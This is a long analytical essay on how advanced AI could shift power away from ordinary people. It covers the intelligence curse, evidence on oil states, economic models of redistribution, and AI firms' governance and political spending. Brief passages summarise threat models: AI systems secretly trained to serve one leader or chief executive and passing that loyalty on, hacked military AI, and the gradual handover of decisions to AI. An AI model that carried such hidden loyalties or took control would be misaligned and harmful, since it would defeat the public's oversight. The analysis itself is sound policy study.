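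Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, shows that leaders can go further. He promoted Swahili, which belonged to no dominant ethnic group, as the national language, and his government removed the official powers of traditional chiefs. Leaders in neighbouring Kenya relied much more openly on their own ethnic groups. In 2004, the economist Edward Miguel compared one rural district in each country. Ethnically mixed communities in the Kenyan district raised considerably less money for their schools than uniform ones did, while those in the Tanzanian district did about as well as uniform ones. Two districts may differ for many reasons, but the comparison suggests that decades of consistent policy can make ethnicity matter less even when the groups remain.

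Other divisions persist after leaders decide to end them. India's constitution of 1950 abolished "untouchability", the practice of shunning people at the bottom of the caste system, yet caste still separated the villagers in Lowe's study almost seventy years later. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, but Chinoy and colleagues found that Americans tend to have a more zero-sum outlook today if they, their parents or their grandparents grew up in a county where slavery was more common in 1860. Later elites helped to prolong slavery's legacy by denying Black Americans the vote and equal schools, so we cannot tell from this case how quickly attitudes would have changed if everyone in power had tried to repair the damage.

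One leader also cannot prevent others from using a division. If a president stops appealing to his ethnic group, a rival can appeal to it instead, as long as doing so wins votes or soldiers. Similarly, a government that disbanded its army could not stop a hostile neighbour from keeping its own. Ending these divisions takes an agreement among competing elites, or rules that remove the advantage of breaking one.

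No decision could stop people from forming groups and caring how their own compares with others. But the boys in the Bristol experiments only gave their own group a few more points, and people can be proud of a football club, a city or a religion all their lives without taking up arms for it. Elites have much more control over whether group membership determines who can vote, get a job or carry a weapon than over whether people form groups.

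## What changes when elites no longer need workers, soldiers or customers?

Elites have always depended on other people. They needed workers to produce things, taxpayers to fund the state, soldiers and police to defend it, and customers for the companies they owned. They also had to avoid provoking a revolt. This dependence gave people leverage even where they had few rights. Advanced AI could weaken each form of dependence, though not necessarily at the same speed.

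### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, that AI would remove the main reasons governments and companies have for looking after people. In their view, powerful organisations invest in people who bring them money, through taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company offers free meals and laundry because a good programmer could leave for a rival.

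Their next premise is that AI will do people's jobs better and more cheaply, so investing in people will stop being profitable. They also expect the income from AI to go to a few companies and states, because building it takes enormous capital. Governments would then get most of their revenue from taxing those companies. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would see a shift towards the Saudi pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. They conclude that states and companies would stop investing in people, who would then lack the money and bargaining power to do anything about it.

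Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human, but Drago and Laine argue that a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no reason to pay for human teachers, even though parents may well want them. They also think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out eventually, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies.

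Even if the claim about motives is right, people may keep some protection after they stop being productive. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions for people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. This spending fits Drago and Laine's theory, which counts votes as a source of power. But the curse could take hold in a democracy only if both votes and labour lost their power.

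### Workers and taxpayers

A strike works when employers cannot easily replace the strikers, however few they are. Suppose AI does 99% of the work of running a country's electricity grid and 50 human technicians do the rest. If nobody else can do their jobs, those 50 people can black out the country. Labour might therefore keep much of its leverage until automation is almost complete, and then lose it quickly. But a government can afford to pay 50 technicians very well, and they would then have little reason to strike for anyone else.

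Even very unequal societies used to involve some mutual dependence, as the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). A feudal lord specialised in fighting, so he needed others to grow his food and a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. He owed them protection in return, and he lived among them. Carvalho thinks human-level AI and humanoid robots could let the owners of capital do without the rest of the population for the first time. The owners would then have no material interest in whether other people were healthy or educated, and if they also lived apart from everyone else, they might lose any sympathy for them. He considers this catastrophe possible but not the most likely outcome.

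Carvalho also describes how the owners of AI could gain the kind of leverage that workers lose. If a country's banks and hospitals relied on one company's models for most of their cognitive work, the company could cut off access, much as a union can call a general strike. This threat would be weaker if anyone could run equally good AI cheaply, which Carvalho thought had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. But cheap AI would not restore workers' leverage, because it would make them even easier to replace.

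Governments could also find it harder to raise taxes. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its payroll and the things it buys. In Carvalho's example, the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house. Nobody buys or sells anything, so those taxes raise nothing.

Drago and Laine fear a government that is rich from AI and indifferent to its citizens, while the government in this example is too poor to help them. This poorer government could tax the family's land or robots instead of their transactions, but only if it could force them to pay. In both cases, the outcome therefore depends on who controls the police and the army.

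### Soldiers, police and the threat of revolt

In the past, new weapons have changed how widely people share power. The Intelligence Curse takes an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. The evidence for this ancient history is patchy, but the mass armies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries may have had a similar effect. Robot armies would resemble bronze weapons if only a few governments or companies could build them.

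Human soldiers also restrain rulers by refusing orders, as the Greek commanders did when Ioannidis told them to attack Turkey. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that AI could remove this check. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable, which would not be necessary if AI did the work.

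Hadshar describes several ways someone could use military AI to seize a country. A government might train its systems to obey the head of state personally instead of the law. A company might secretly train the systems it sells to the government to serve its chief executive, and those systems might pass the same loyalty on to the next generation. A foreign power might hack the military's systems. The force could be small, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

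No army can yet fight without people, and automation would not necessarily make coups easier. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to use in a coup than human soldiers, whom a plotter can bribe or frighten. Automation could make rulers more or less accountable, depending on whose orders the machines follow and whether outsiders can verify this.

Some governments have already used AI to control protest. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems in China during the 2010s. According to Carvalho's summary of their 2023 findings, local governments bought more of this technology after unrest, and the purchases then reduced unrest. To isolate the technology's effect, the economists used the fact that people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to fewer extra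 protests where the police had bought more facial recognition. The purchases also encouraged further innovation in surveillance, and a companion study found that China was exporting the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

Facial recognition had made unrest less common in China, but it did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many cities demonstrated against strict Covid controls. The government, which still needed people to work, dropped most of the controls within weeks, although a fast-spreading variant and a weak economy gave it other reasons to do so.

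Automation might also make repression more attractive. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model of how governments choose between redistribution, limits on automation and repression. In the model, automation and repression each make the other more worthwhile. One plausible reason is that people who lose their jobs have more to protest about, while the elite has less to lose from a crackdown when it no longer needs the protesters' labor.

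The earlier model of concessions can show what would happen if revolt became permanently impossible. In its worked example, citizens needed transfers worth 100 units not to revolt, and the elite could pay at most 60 in one year. If citizens can revolt this year but never again, the elite will have no reason to pay them in later years. They can then expect at most 60 units, so the elite has to extend the vote or fight. If citizens cannot revolt even this year, the elite gives them nothing. Two equally rich and selfish elites could therefore behave very differently, depending on whether citizens seriously threaten revolt before technology makes it impossible.

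Even the vote might not satisfy citizens who expect the elite to take it back. The original model assumes that the elite cannot do this, but an elite that no longer feared revolt might. If voters would take 20 units a year, the vote must last at least seven years to be worth 100 units to them today. Citizens who expected robot police in five years should therefore reject it. They would have to revolt or demand something harder to reverse, such as a share in the control of the robots.

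### What oil money has done to governments

Drago and Laine base much of their case on the resource curse, a term that Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces to a 1993 work by Richard Auty. The evidence for the curse is more mixed than writers on AI sometimes suggest. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

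Oman is one of the better examples of a ruler using oil money to help his people. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

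Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to fear. They argue that rulers with oil money normally enrich themselves and neglect everybody else, but build a welfare state when they face a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but are not reassured by it, because a ruler who gives way to a threat can return to repression later, and they expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt hopeless.

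Oman's history does not fully support the first of these worries. The rebellion was over by 1976, yet public services kept improving for decades. Qaboos may have wanted to help his people, or he may have feared another rebellion. When protests reached Oman in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs. Oman's history therefore cannot show how a ruler would behave if he knew nobody could ever threaten him.

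Cross-country research has focused on whether oil prevents democracy. Simple comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. Bad government may also cause oil dependence by ruining other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid both problems by following each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

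Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed these data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and its income, and after that oil wealth did make authoritarian countries less likely to become democracies. If this is right, the harm comes from rulers controlling the money, not from the oil itself. The political effect of AI income would then depend heavily on whether it went to governments, companies or directly to the public.

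Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most stable democracies. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised its finance ministry, doubts that other countries could easily copy it. By the time Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, effective courts and a press that watched the government closely. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

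A long democratic history is not always necessary, though. *Natural resources curse or blessing* (van der Ploeg, 2011) groups Botswana with Norway as a success, yet Botswana had been independent for only about a year when prospectors found its first large diamond deposit in 1967. It has held regular elections ever since, and the party that had governed from independence left office after losing in 2024. Democracy is also not always enough. Venezuela had been a democracy since 1958 when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976, but an elected government began to dismantle that democracy around the turn of the century.

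Norway shows that institutions built before a windfall can survive it, but it has never faced the situation Drago and Laine describe. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxes on people who work. Norwegians also staff the ministries and the police, and the army still conscripts young men and women. A government that tried to ignore its citizens would soon run into trouble. A proper test of the intelligence curse would require a country like Norway where machines did all these jobs.

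### Would owners still need customers?

According to a popular story, Henry Ford paid his workers well so they could afford his cars. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Gilles Saint-Paul (2025) asks whether the owners of advanced technology might share income for a similar reason. In his model, owners control policy and care only about profit, so they share income only if it serves their own interests.

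People in the model buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, and take one unit of each until their money runs out. A good's number gives its place in this order, so good 0.2 might be bread and good 1.2 a restaurant meal. Anyone can make any good by an old method at a cost of 1. One owner per good also has a modern method that costs 0.5. The owner can't charge more than 1, because competitors using the old method would then undercut them. AI has replaced all the skilled workers, so everyone else earns 1 from unskilled labour.

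Without a tax, workers can afford the goods ranked from 0 to 1. The owner of each of these goods earns 0.5, and the owners of higher-ranked goods sell nothing. Now suppose the government taxes profits at 50% and gives the money to workers. The first 0.25 it collects lets them buy more goods, which creates more profit and therefore more tax. In the end, workers receive 0.33 and can afford the goods ranked up to 1.33.

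| Tax on profits | Payment to workers | Highest good they can afford | After-tax profit on a basic good | After-tax profit on good 1.2 | Total after-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One third | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The owner of good 1.2 wants a tax of one third, the lowest rate at which workers can afford that good. Makers of basic goods want no tax, because everyone buys from them anyway. If the owner of good 1.2 could decide alone, workers would get their payment. Saint-Paul also considers what happens when owners compete to influence politicians with money. A tax of one third would cost the makers of basic goods 0.17 in total and gain the makers of goods between 1 and 1.2 only 0.07, so the makers of basic goods can outbid them. He shows that this kind of lobbying leads to whatever policy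 gives owners the highest total profit, which here is no redistribution.

Some owners might prefer to block AI. If the state could collect no more than 20% of profits, workers could afford nothing above good 1.11, and the owner of good 1.2 would have no customers. That owner might do better if companies had to keep their skilled workers, who would earn enough to buy good 1.2. With lobbying, makers of basic goods might also oppose AI if they expected it to bring high taxes, for instance because of public pressure. So an elite may split over AI, with some owners wanting to preserve a middle class purely out of self-interest.

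Saint-Paul assumes that owners are too few for their own purchases to affect which goods companies mass-produce, so he does not ask what happens when owners can get everything they want from AI. But the figures suggest an answer. Under the 50% tax, total profit falls by 0.17, exactly the cost of making the extra goods that workers buy. In effect, the owners have paid for those goods and given them away. One owner can gain from this because other owners pay most of the tax, but owners as a group cannot. They profit from selling to workers only because workers have labour to offer in return.

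If AI did all the work, workers would have nothing to offer. Carvalho's family with its household robots would not need customers, since it gets what it wants without selling anything. Drago and Laine expect that much of the economy could come to operate without human consumers. Mines could supply factories that build rockets for an owner who wants to settle Mars, without anyone selling goods to the public. The need for customers would therefore protect ordinary people only while they had labour or property to trade.

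However, abundance would make it cheaper for owners to be generous. If the modern method cost 0.01 instead of 0.5, a 50% tax would let workers buy almost twice as many goods, while total profit would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98. Owners who cared only about profit would still lobby against the tax, but a little sympathy or fear could change the result. In an extension of the model, Saint-Paul supposes that owners also get a fixed benefit from staying in business, which he assumes is smaller than the cost of making one unit by the modern method. His equations imply that if the benefit were larger than that cost, owners as a group would gain from redistribution, as long as the makers of luxuries could lobby too. At a cost of 0.01, even slight pride in running a company would be a large enough benefit.

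Still, people do not always help others, even when helping is cheap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that rich countries let people in poor countries starve even though preventing it would cost very little. Rich countries typically spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and benefits at home, and about a third of 1% on foreign aid. Sympathy for compatriots explains part of this gap, but people abroad also have no vote in the countries that could help them.

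### Can laws hold without leverage?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law and democracy do not merely follow capital. Voters have often taxed owners who had far more money than they did, which partly supports his view. Owners also need the law. If two of them claim the same mine, they need a court whose decision both will accept, and a court that sold its rulings to the highest bidder would be dangerous to all but the richest. A country's institutions may also survive because officials expect one another to follow the rules, so anyone who breaks them risks being isolated.

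These are good reasons to doubt that democracy would collapse as soon as wages did. But no democracy has yet had to rely on law and habit alone. The voters who taxed the rich in the past could also strike, and the officials who enforced those taxes had families who depended on public services.

Hadshar worries that elections and courts could continue without restraining anyone. In the interview she imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, which favour candidates who suit those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the most generous payments. These voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain, while a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what information people see.

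Her article for 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why voters might not notice or respond in time. Events could move too fast for elections held every few years to affect them. People might depend on AI advisers subtly biased towards the companies that made them. Officials who could have warned the public might have lost their jobs to AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, quotes her as doubting that checks which evolved for "human speeds and human capability levels" would work when large AI workforces could go around them.

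Hadshar does not think this is inevitable. AI may improve slowly enough for rivals to catch up with the leading company, and competition might give ordinary people access to very capable systems. If people did not trust AI to do what its users wanted, an ambitious leader would hesitate to use it for a coup. Journalists, voters and officials would also resist if they understood what was happening. She adds that most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, because they would lose out to whoever ended up in control.

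### A permanent underclass, or no human elite at all

In Silicon Valley, fear of losing out has produced a popular idea that people have only a few years left to escape a "permanent underclass". On this view, AI will soon end social mobility, so anyone who wants a good future should get rich first. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observes that the people spreading this idea are already well-off and worry that they will be merely comfortable while a few oligarchs enjoy everything AI can offer.

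The programmer Fernando Borretti thinks money would not protect wealthy elites. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), he imagines a society in which AI does all the work and the state holds all the weapons. The few shareholders no longer manage companies, command troops or do anything else the state needs. Their wealth consists of legal claims that the state can choose not to respect. In a serious war, he expects the government to seize their factories as soon as they object to its orders.

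Governments today have good reason not to confiscate property, because people who fear confiscation invest and work less. Borretti argues that obedient AI would remove this restraint, because it would go back to work as soon as ownership changed. Even without AI, a state can defeat a very rich owner. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, in 2003, and a state company later took over most of his oil business.

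But Borretti may underestimate owners who control technology that a government depends on. Ukraine has needed Musk's satellites in its war with Russia, and a company that supplied an army's AI could have much more influence than Musk has had there. If the company had built in the secret loyalties that Hadshar describes, it might even be able to take over the state. Borretti replies that states do not let companies own fighter jets or nuclear weapons and would not let them control autonomous weapons either. That is plausible for a government that understands what it is buying, but less plausible for one that relies on the supplier to check the product.

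In the last step of Borretti's argument, the human rulers lose power too. People need sleep, know less than AI and take longer to decide. A government that waited for its president to wake up could lose a war to one that let AI respond immediately. This would be much like the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Borretti's AI can be obedient at first and in control at the end because leaders could hand over one decision after another to systems that did exactly what they asked. The argument is weaker if states can agree to keep people in charge, or if no war is so closely fought that a few hours' delay would matter.

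If owners took Borretti's warning seriously, they might want limits on the state while they still had enough influence to get them. In Ansell and Samuels's account, merchants and industrialists once sought representation for much the same reason. Independent courts and an elected parliament would protect the owners from confiscation and might also protect other people from the owners. But the owners could instead ask for a constitution that protected only property, and they would have little reason to offer more to people whose support they did not need.

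## What do the people who control AI say and do about sharing power?

Some owners won a protection of this kind in November 2026, when Californians voted to ban new taxes on financial assets. Technology billionaires had put the measure on the ballot. Yet the heads of several AI companies have called for higher taxes on the rich, and one has written that people like him should give away their power as well as their money. Company voting rules and campaign finance records let readers compare some of these statements with what AI leaders and other technology billionaires have done.

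### Offers of income

Musk and Altman both favour a basic income, but OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 was more specific. It suggested raising more revenue from capital, including through higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", corporate income and lasting profits from AI (Fortune, 2026). It also proposed a public wealth fund and dividends for citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), and Altman called the paper a starting point. If such a fund held shares in AI companies, whoever ran it would have the votes, not the citizens who received the dividends.

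Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told CNN in May 2025 that AI companies might need to pay a special tax. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, quotes him as adding that it was "definitely not in my economic interest" to say so. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He and Anthropic's six other co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of at about $3.7 billion each that month. The gifts could do a great deal of good, but each founder would have kept about $740 million and would hardly have to live differently.

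Amodei also offers billionaires a selfish reason to accept such taxes. He writes that if they don't support a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Earl Grey defended Britain's 1832 reform in much the same way. But this argument works only while ordinary people have the power to force change, and Amodei warns in the same essay that they may lose their economic leverage. A billionaire who accepted both claims might try to hold out until the threat had passed.

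Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been less specific. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI could bring "radical abundance", and he treated its fair distribution as a political question. In a public letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta criticised rivals who want AI to do all valuable work while "humanity will live on a dole of its output", and said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence. This comes closer to sharing control than a monthly payment does, because a very capable assistant could help someone start a company or organise a protest. But Meta would still decide what the assistant could do, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it made open source.

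### Offers of control

Statements about giving up control are rarer and vaguer. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened "almost by accident". Discussing economic power in his January essay, he wrote that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The remedies he lists there are mostly taxes, philanthropy and keeping companies out of political alliances. He also supports some regulation, which does transfer control, since a government that can forbid a product can overrule the company that makes it.

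Altman wrote in June 2025 that superintelligence should not be too concentrated with any person, company or country. In 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI models, but two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

Musk has been the most open about wanting to keep control. On a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, he said he worried about building an "enormous robot army" if shareholders could later remove him. The next month, shareholders approved a pay plan that could eventually raise his stake to about a quarter of the company. Whoever replaced him might make worse use of the robots, but every ruler can give this reason for staying in office, and it becomes more persuasive as what he controls becomes more dangerous.

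### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

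If the board had nine seats, the trust would fill at least five, and the founders could fill the other four even if every other shareholder opposed them. Since boards normally appoint chief executives, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei, and the founders' special share alone would not let them replace those directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who vote on certain limited matters, side with them. He expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely. Public investors could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

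The special share pays no dividends and has no other economic rights. The pledge therefore gives away income but not control, because the 50.1% vote stays the same even if a founder gives away 80% or all of their ordinary shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders lose this vote only after the number of them in their holding company has been below three for 90 days.

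Zuckerberg would lose much of his voting power at Meta if he gave away most of his shares. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes with roughly 14% of the shares, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. A share drops to one vote if he sells it or gives it to an independent charity, so giving away 80% of his shares in this way would leave him with only about 22% of the votes. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could donate most of his fortune and stay in charge. It dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a shareholder lawsuit was due to go to trial. Anthropic's special share serves the same purpose.

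A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business, although it owned only about 26% of the business when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Altman received no shares, and on paper he has much less control than Zuckerberg or Musk. But nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves.

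The table shows who can choose most of the board at each company or its parent.

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 50.1% on general matters |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Altman received no shares in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Just over half in 2025 |
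| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% in 2025 |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Elon Musk | More than 80% |

Formal rules have already failed once at OpenAI. In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg it was important that the board could fire him, and in November the board fired him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The employees won because OpenAI could not develop its models without them. Anthropic's written rules give its employees some of this leverage, since the founders need them to overrule the trust.

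Employees can restrain a company by threatening to resign, but only as long as it needs them. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. OpenAI also aims to automate AI research. If either company succeeds, its employees could keep their formal votes, but a threat to resign would matter much less.

### Campaign money in 2026

AI executives and investors also tried to influence who would regulate them. They gave money mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

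Two networks spent most of this money. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among its largest donors. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, had significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

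The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of powerful AI. Sledge calculates that they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary for Congress, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Bores lost, but the result was arguably a defeat for Leading the Future too, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

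Leading the Future did little better in November. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who had mocked her as "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that cryptocurrency and AI groups, which together spent $250 million, won the races their candidates were always likely to win, but most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

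OpenAI's staff also had some influence. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after employees objected. They also argue that voters wanted AI regulation so strongly that no amount of money could have reversed the result. Democrats generally did well in 2026, so it is hard to tell how many of these Republicans lost because of AI. Still, a lot of money failed to buy a friendly Congress at a time when voters and AI company employees could still push back.

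Leading the Future was trying to reduce outside control over AI companies, while Public First was trying to increase it, including over its own backer, Anthropic. This is evidence that Anthropic acts on its stated support for regulation, though an established company may gain from rules that new rivals find expensive to follow. Both networks also used private fortunes to help choose legislators, which most people who worry about AI can't do.

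### California's billionaire tax

Wealthy opponents had more success in California. Under Proposition 40, anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 and had a fortune of more than $1 billion would have paid 5% of it, once, with about 90% of the money going to health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%. *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reports that opponents put $378.4 million into defeating it and promoting two counter-measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million. The opponents' total was almost five times what AI super PACs spent on Congress, though the donors were mostly different people.

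Sergey Brin gave about $102 million to help defeat California's wealth tax. He co-founded Google and, together with Larry Page, can outvote all other shareholders combined in the company that owns Google DeepMind. Wright and Duffy (2026), in *A Google co-founder is spending $100 million to defeat California’s wealth tax*, put his fortune at around $270 billion. If he had owed the tax, his bill would have been about $13.5 billion, so the donation would have made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by at least 0.8 percentage points.

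The tax's supporters faced the same collective action problem as workers deciding whether to strike. The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). That is about $2,500 for each Californian, mostly in health care. No ordinary resident would spend even $10,000 to win that, whereas Brin had enough at stake to pay for a large campaign alone.

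The billionaires also made the tax harder to bring back. Proposition 42 bans new taxes on financial assets and some other kinds of property. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires gave $159 million to promote it, while advertisements presented it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. It passed narrowly. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) explains that state legislators cannot override it and only another popular vote can repeal it. By spending money on a single election, the donors gained a lasting legal right. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it may now have to persuade voters to repeal Proposition 42 as well as to approve the tax.

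Money was only one reason Proposition 40 failed. Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, warned that it would drive rich residents away and said he preferred a national tax on billionaires, and the California Teachers Association also opposed it. In the same election, Californians indefinitely extended a higher tax rate on individual incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington state upheld a tax on household incomes above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, after campaigns that cost far less. The rich may fight wealth taxes harder than income taxes because founders' fortunes consist largely of shares, and selling shares to pay a tax can reduce their voting power in their companies. A single 5% levy would have reduced their control only slightly, but repeated levies could reduce it much more.

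Not every technology billionaire objected. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January that he was fine with whatever taxes California chose to impose. In his essay that month, Amodei didn't mention California but criticised "poorly designed wealth taxes" as a response to AI. This is consistent with his support for better-designed taxes, but a less sincere person could take the same position indefinitely by finding a flaw in every tax that had a chance of passing.

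### Generosity in surveys and experiments

Research on wealthy people also suggests that they are more willing to share income than control. For a 2019 article, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies. Most were Democrats, and about four in five supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But they were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats, and most wanted labour unions to have less influence.

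Entrepreneurs can pay taxes and still run their companies, but regulators and unions can tell them what to do. OpenAI fit this pattern in 2026, when it called for higher taxes on capital while its president financed a campaign for lighter regulation. Anthropic's record fits it less well. The survey also predates ChatGPT by several years, and many technology leaders have since moved to the right. Its respondents could support higher taxes without paying anything, whereas Brin and his allies in California faced an actual tax bill.

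Experiments with real money avoid that weakness, but the sums are small. In 2015 Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy reported on games with more than 600 clients of a Dutch bank, each of whom had at least €1 million. Participants divided €100 between themselves and a stranger. When the stranger had a low income and had to accept the split, the millionaires gave away about €71 on average, more than participants had given in any earlier study of this kind. They gave less when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

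The result is encouraging for anyone who fears that the rich will abandon people who cannot threaten them, because these millionaires gave most to people with no leverage. But €100 was at most a ten-thousandth of a participant's wealth. The millionaires also gave less when the other person had a little power over the decision, in the form of a veto, perhaps because the veto made them think of the exchange as a negotiation instead of a gift.

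Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits studied about 200 students at Yale Law School, which has trained presidents, senators and Supreme Court justices. The students repeatedly divided money with an anonymous person, and the cost of giving changed each time. If a student has to give up $2 for the other person to receive $1, someone who values equality will give up more to keep the two amounts close, while someone who values efficiency will give up less because giving reduces the total. About four fifths of the students leaned towards efficiency, compared with about half of a broad sample of Americans. The students were also more selfish on average than that sample. Their choices in the game had some connection to real ones, since students who cared more about equality were later more likely to work for non-profit organisations.

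In 2023, Alain Cohn and colleagues studied a group closer to today's elites. They reported that Americans in roughly the top 5% financially accepted more inequality between two other people than the rest of the population did. The participants had no money of their own at stake, so selfishness can't explain the difference. Most of the wealthier participants were professionals, though, with far less wealth and power than the founder of an AI company.

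Fehr and his colleagues asked students to give up control in their card game, but nobody in these studies was asked to do so. A closer test would let millionaires choose between giving a poor stranger €70 of the €100 and letting the stranger divide the money.

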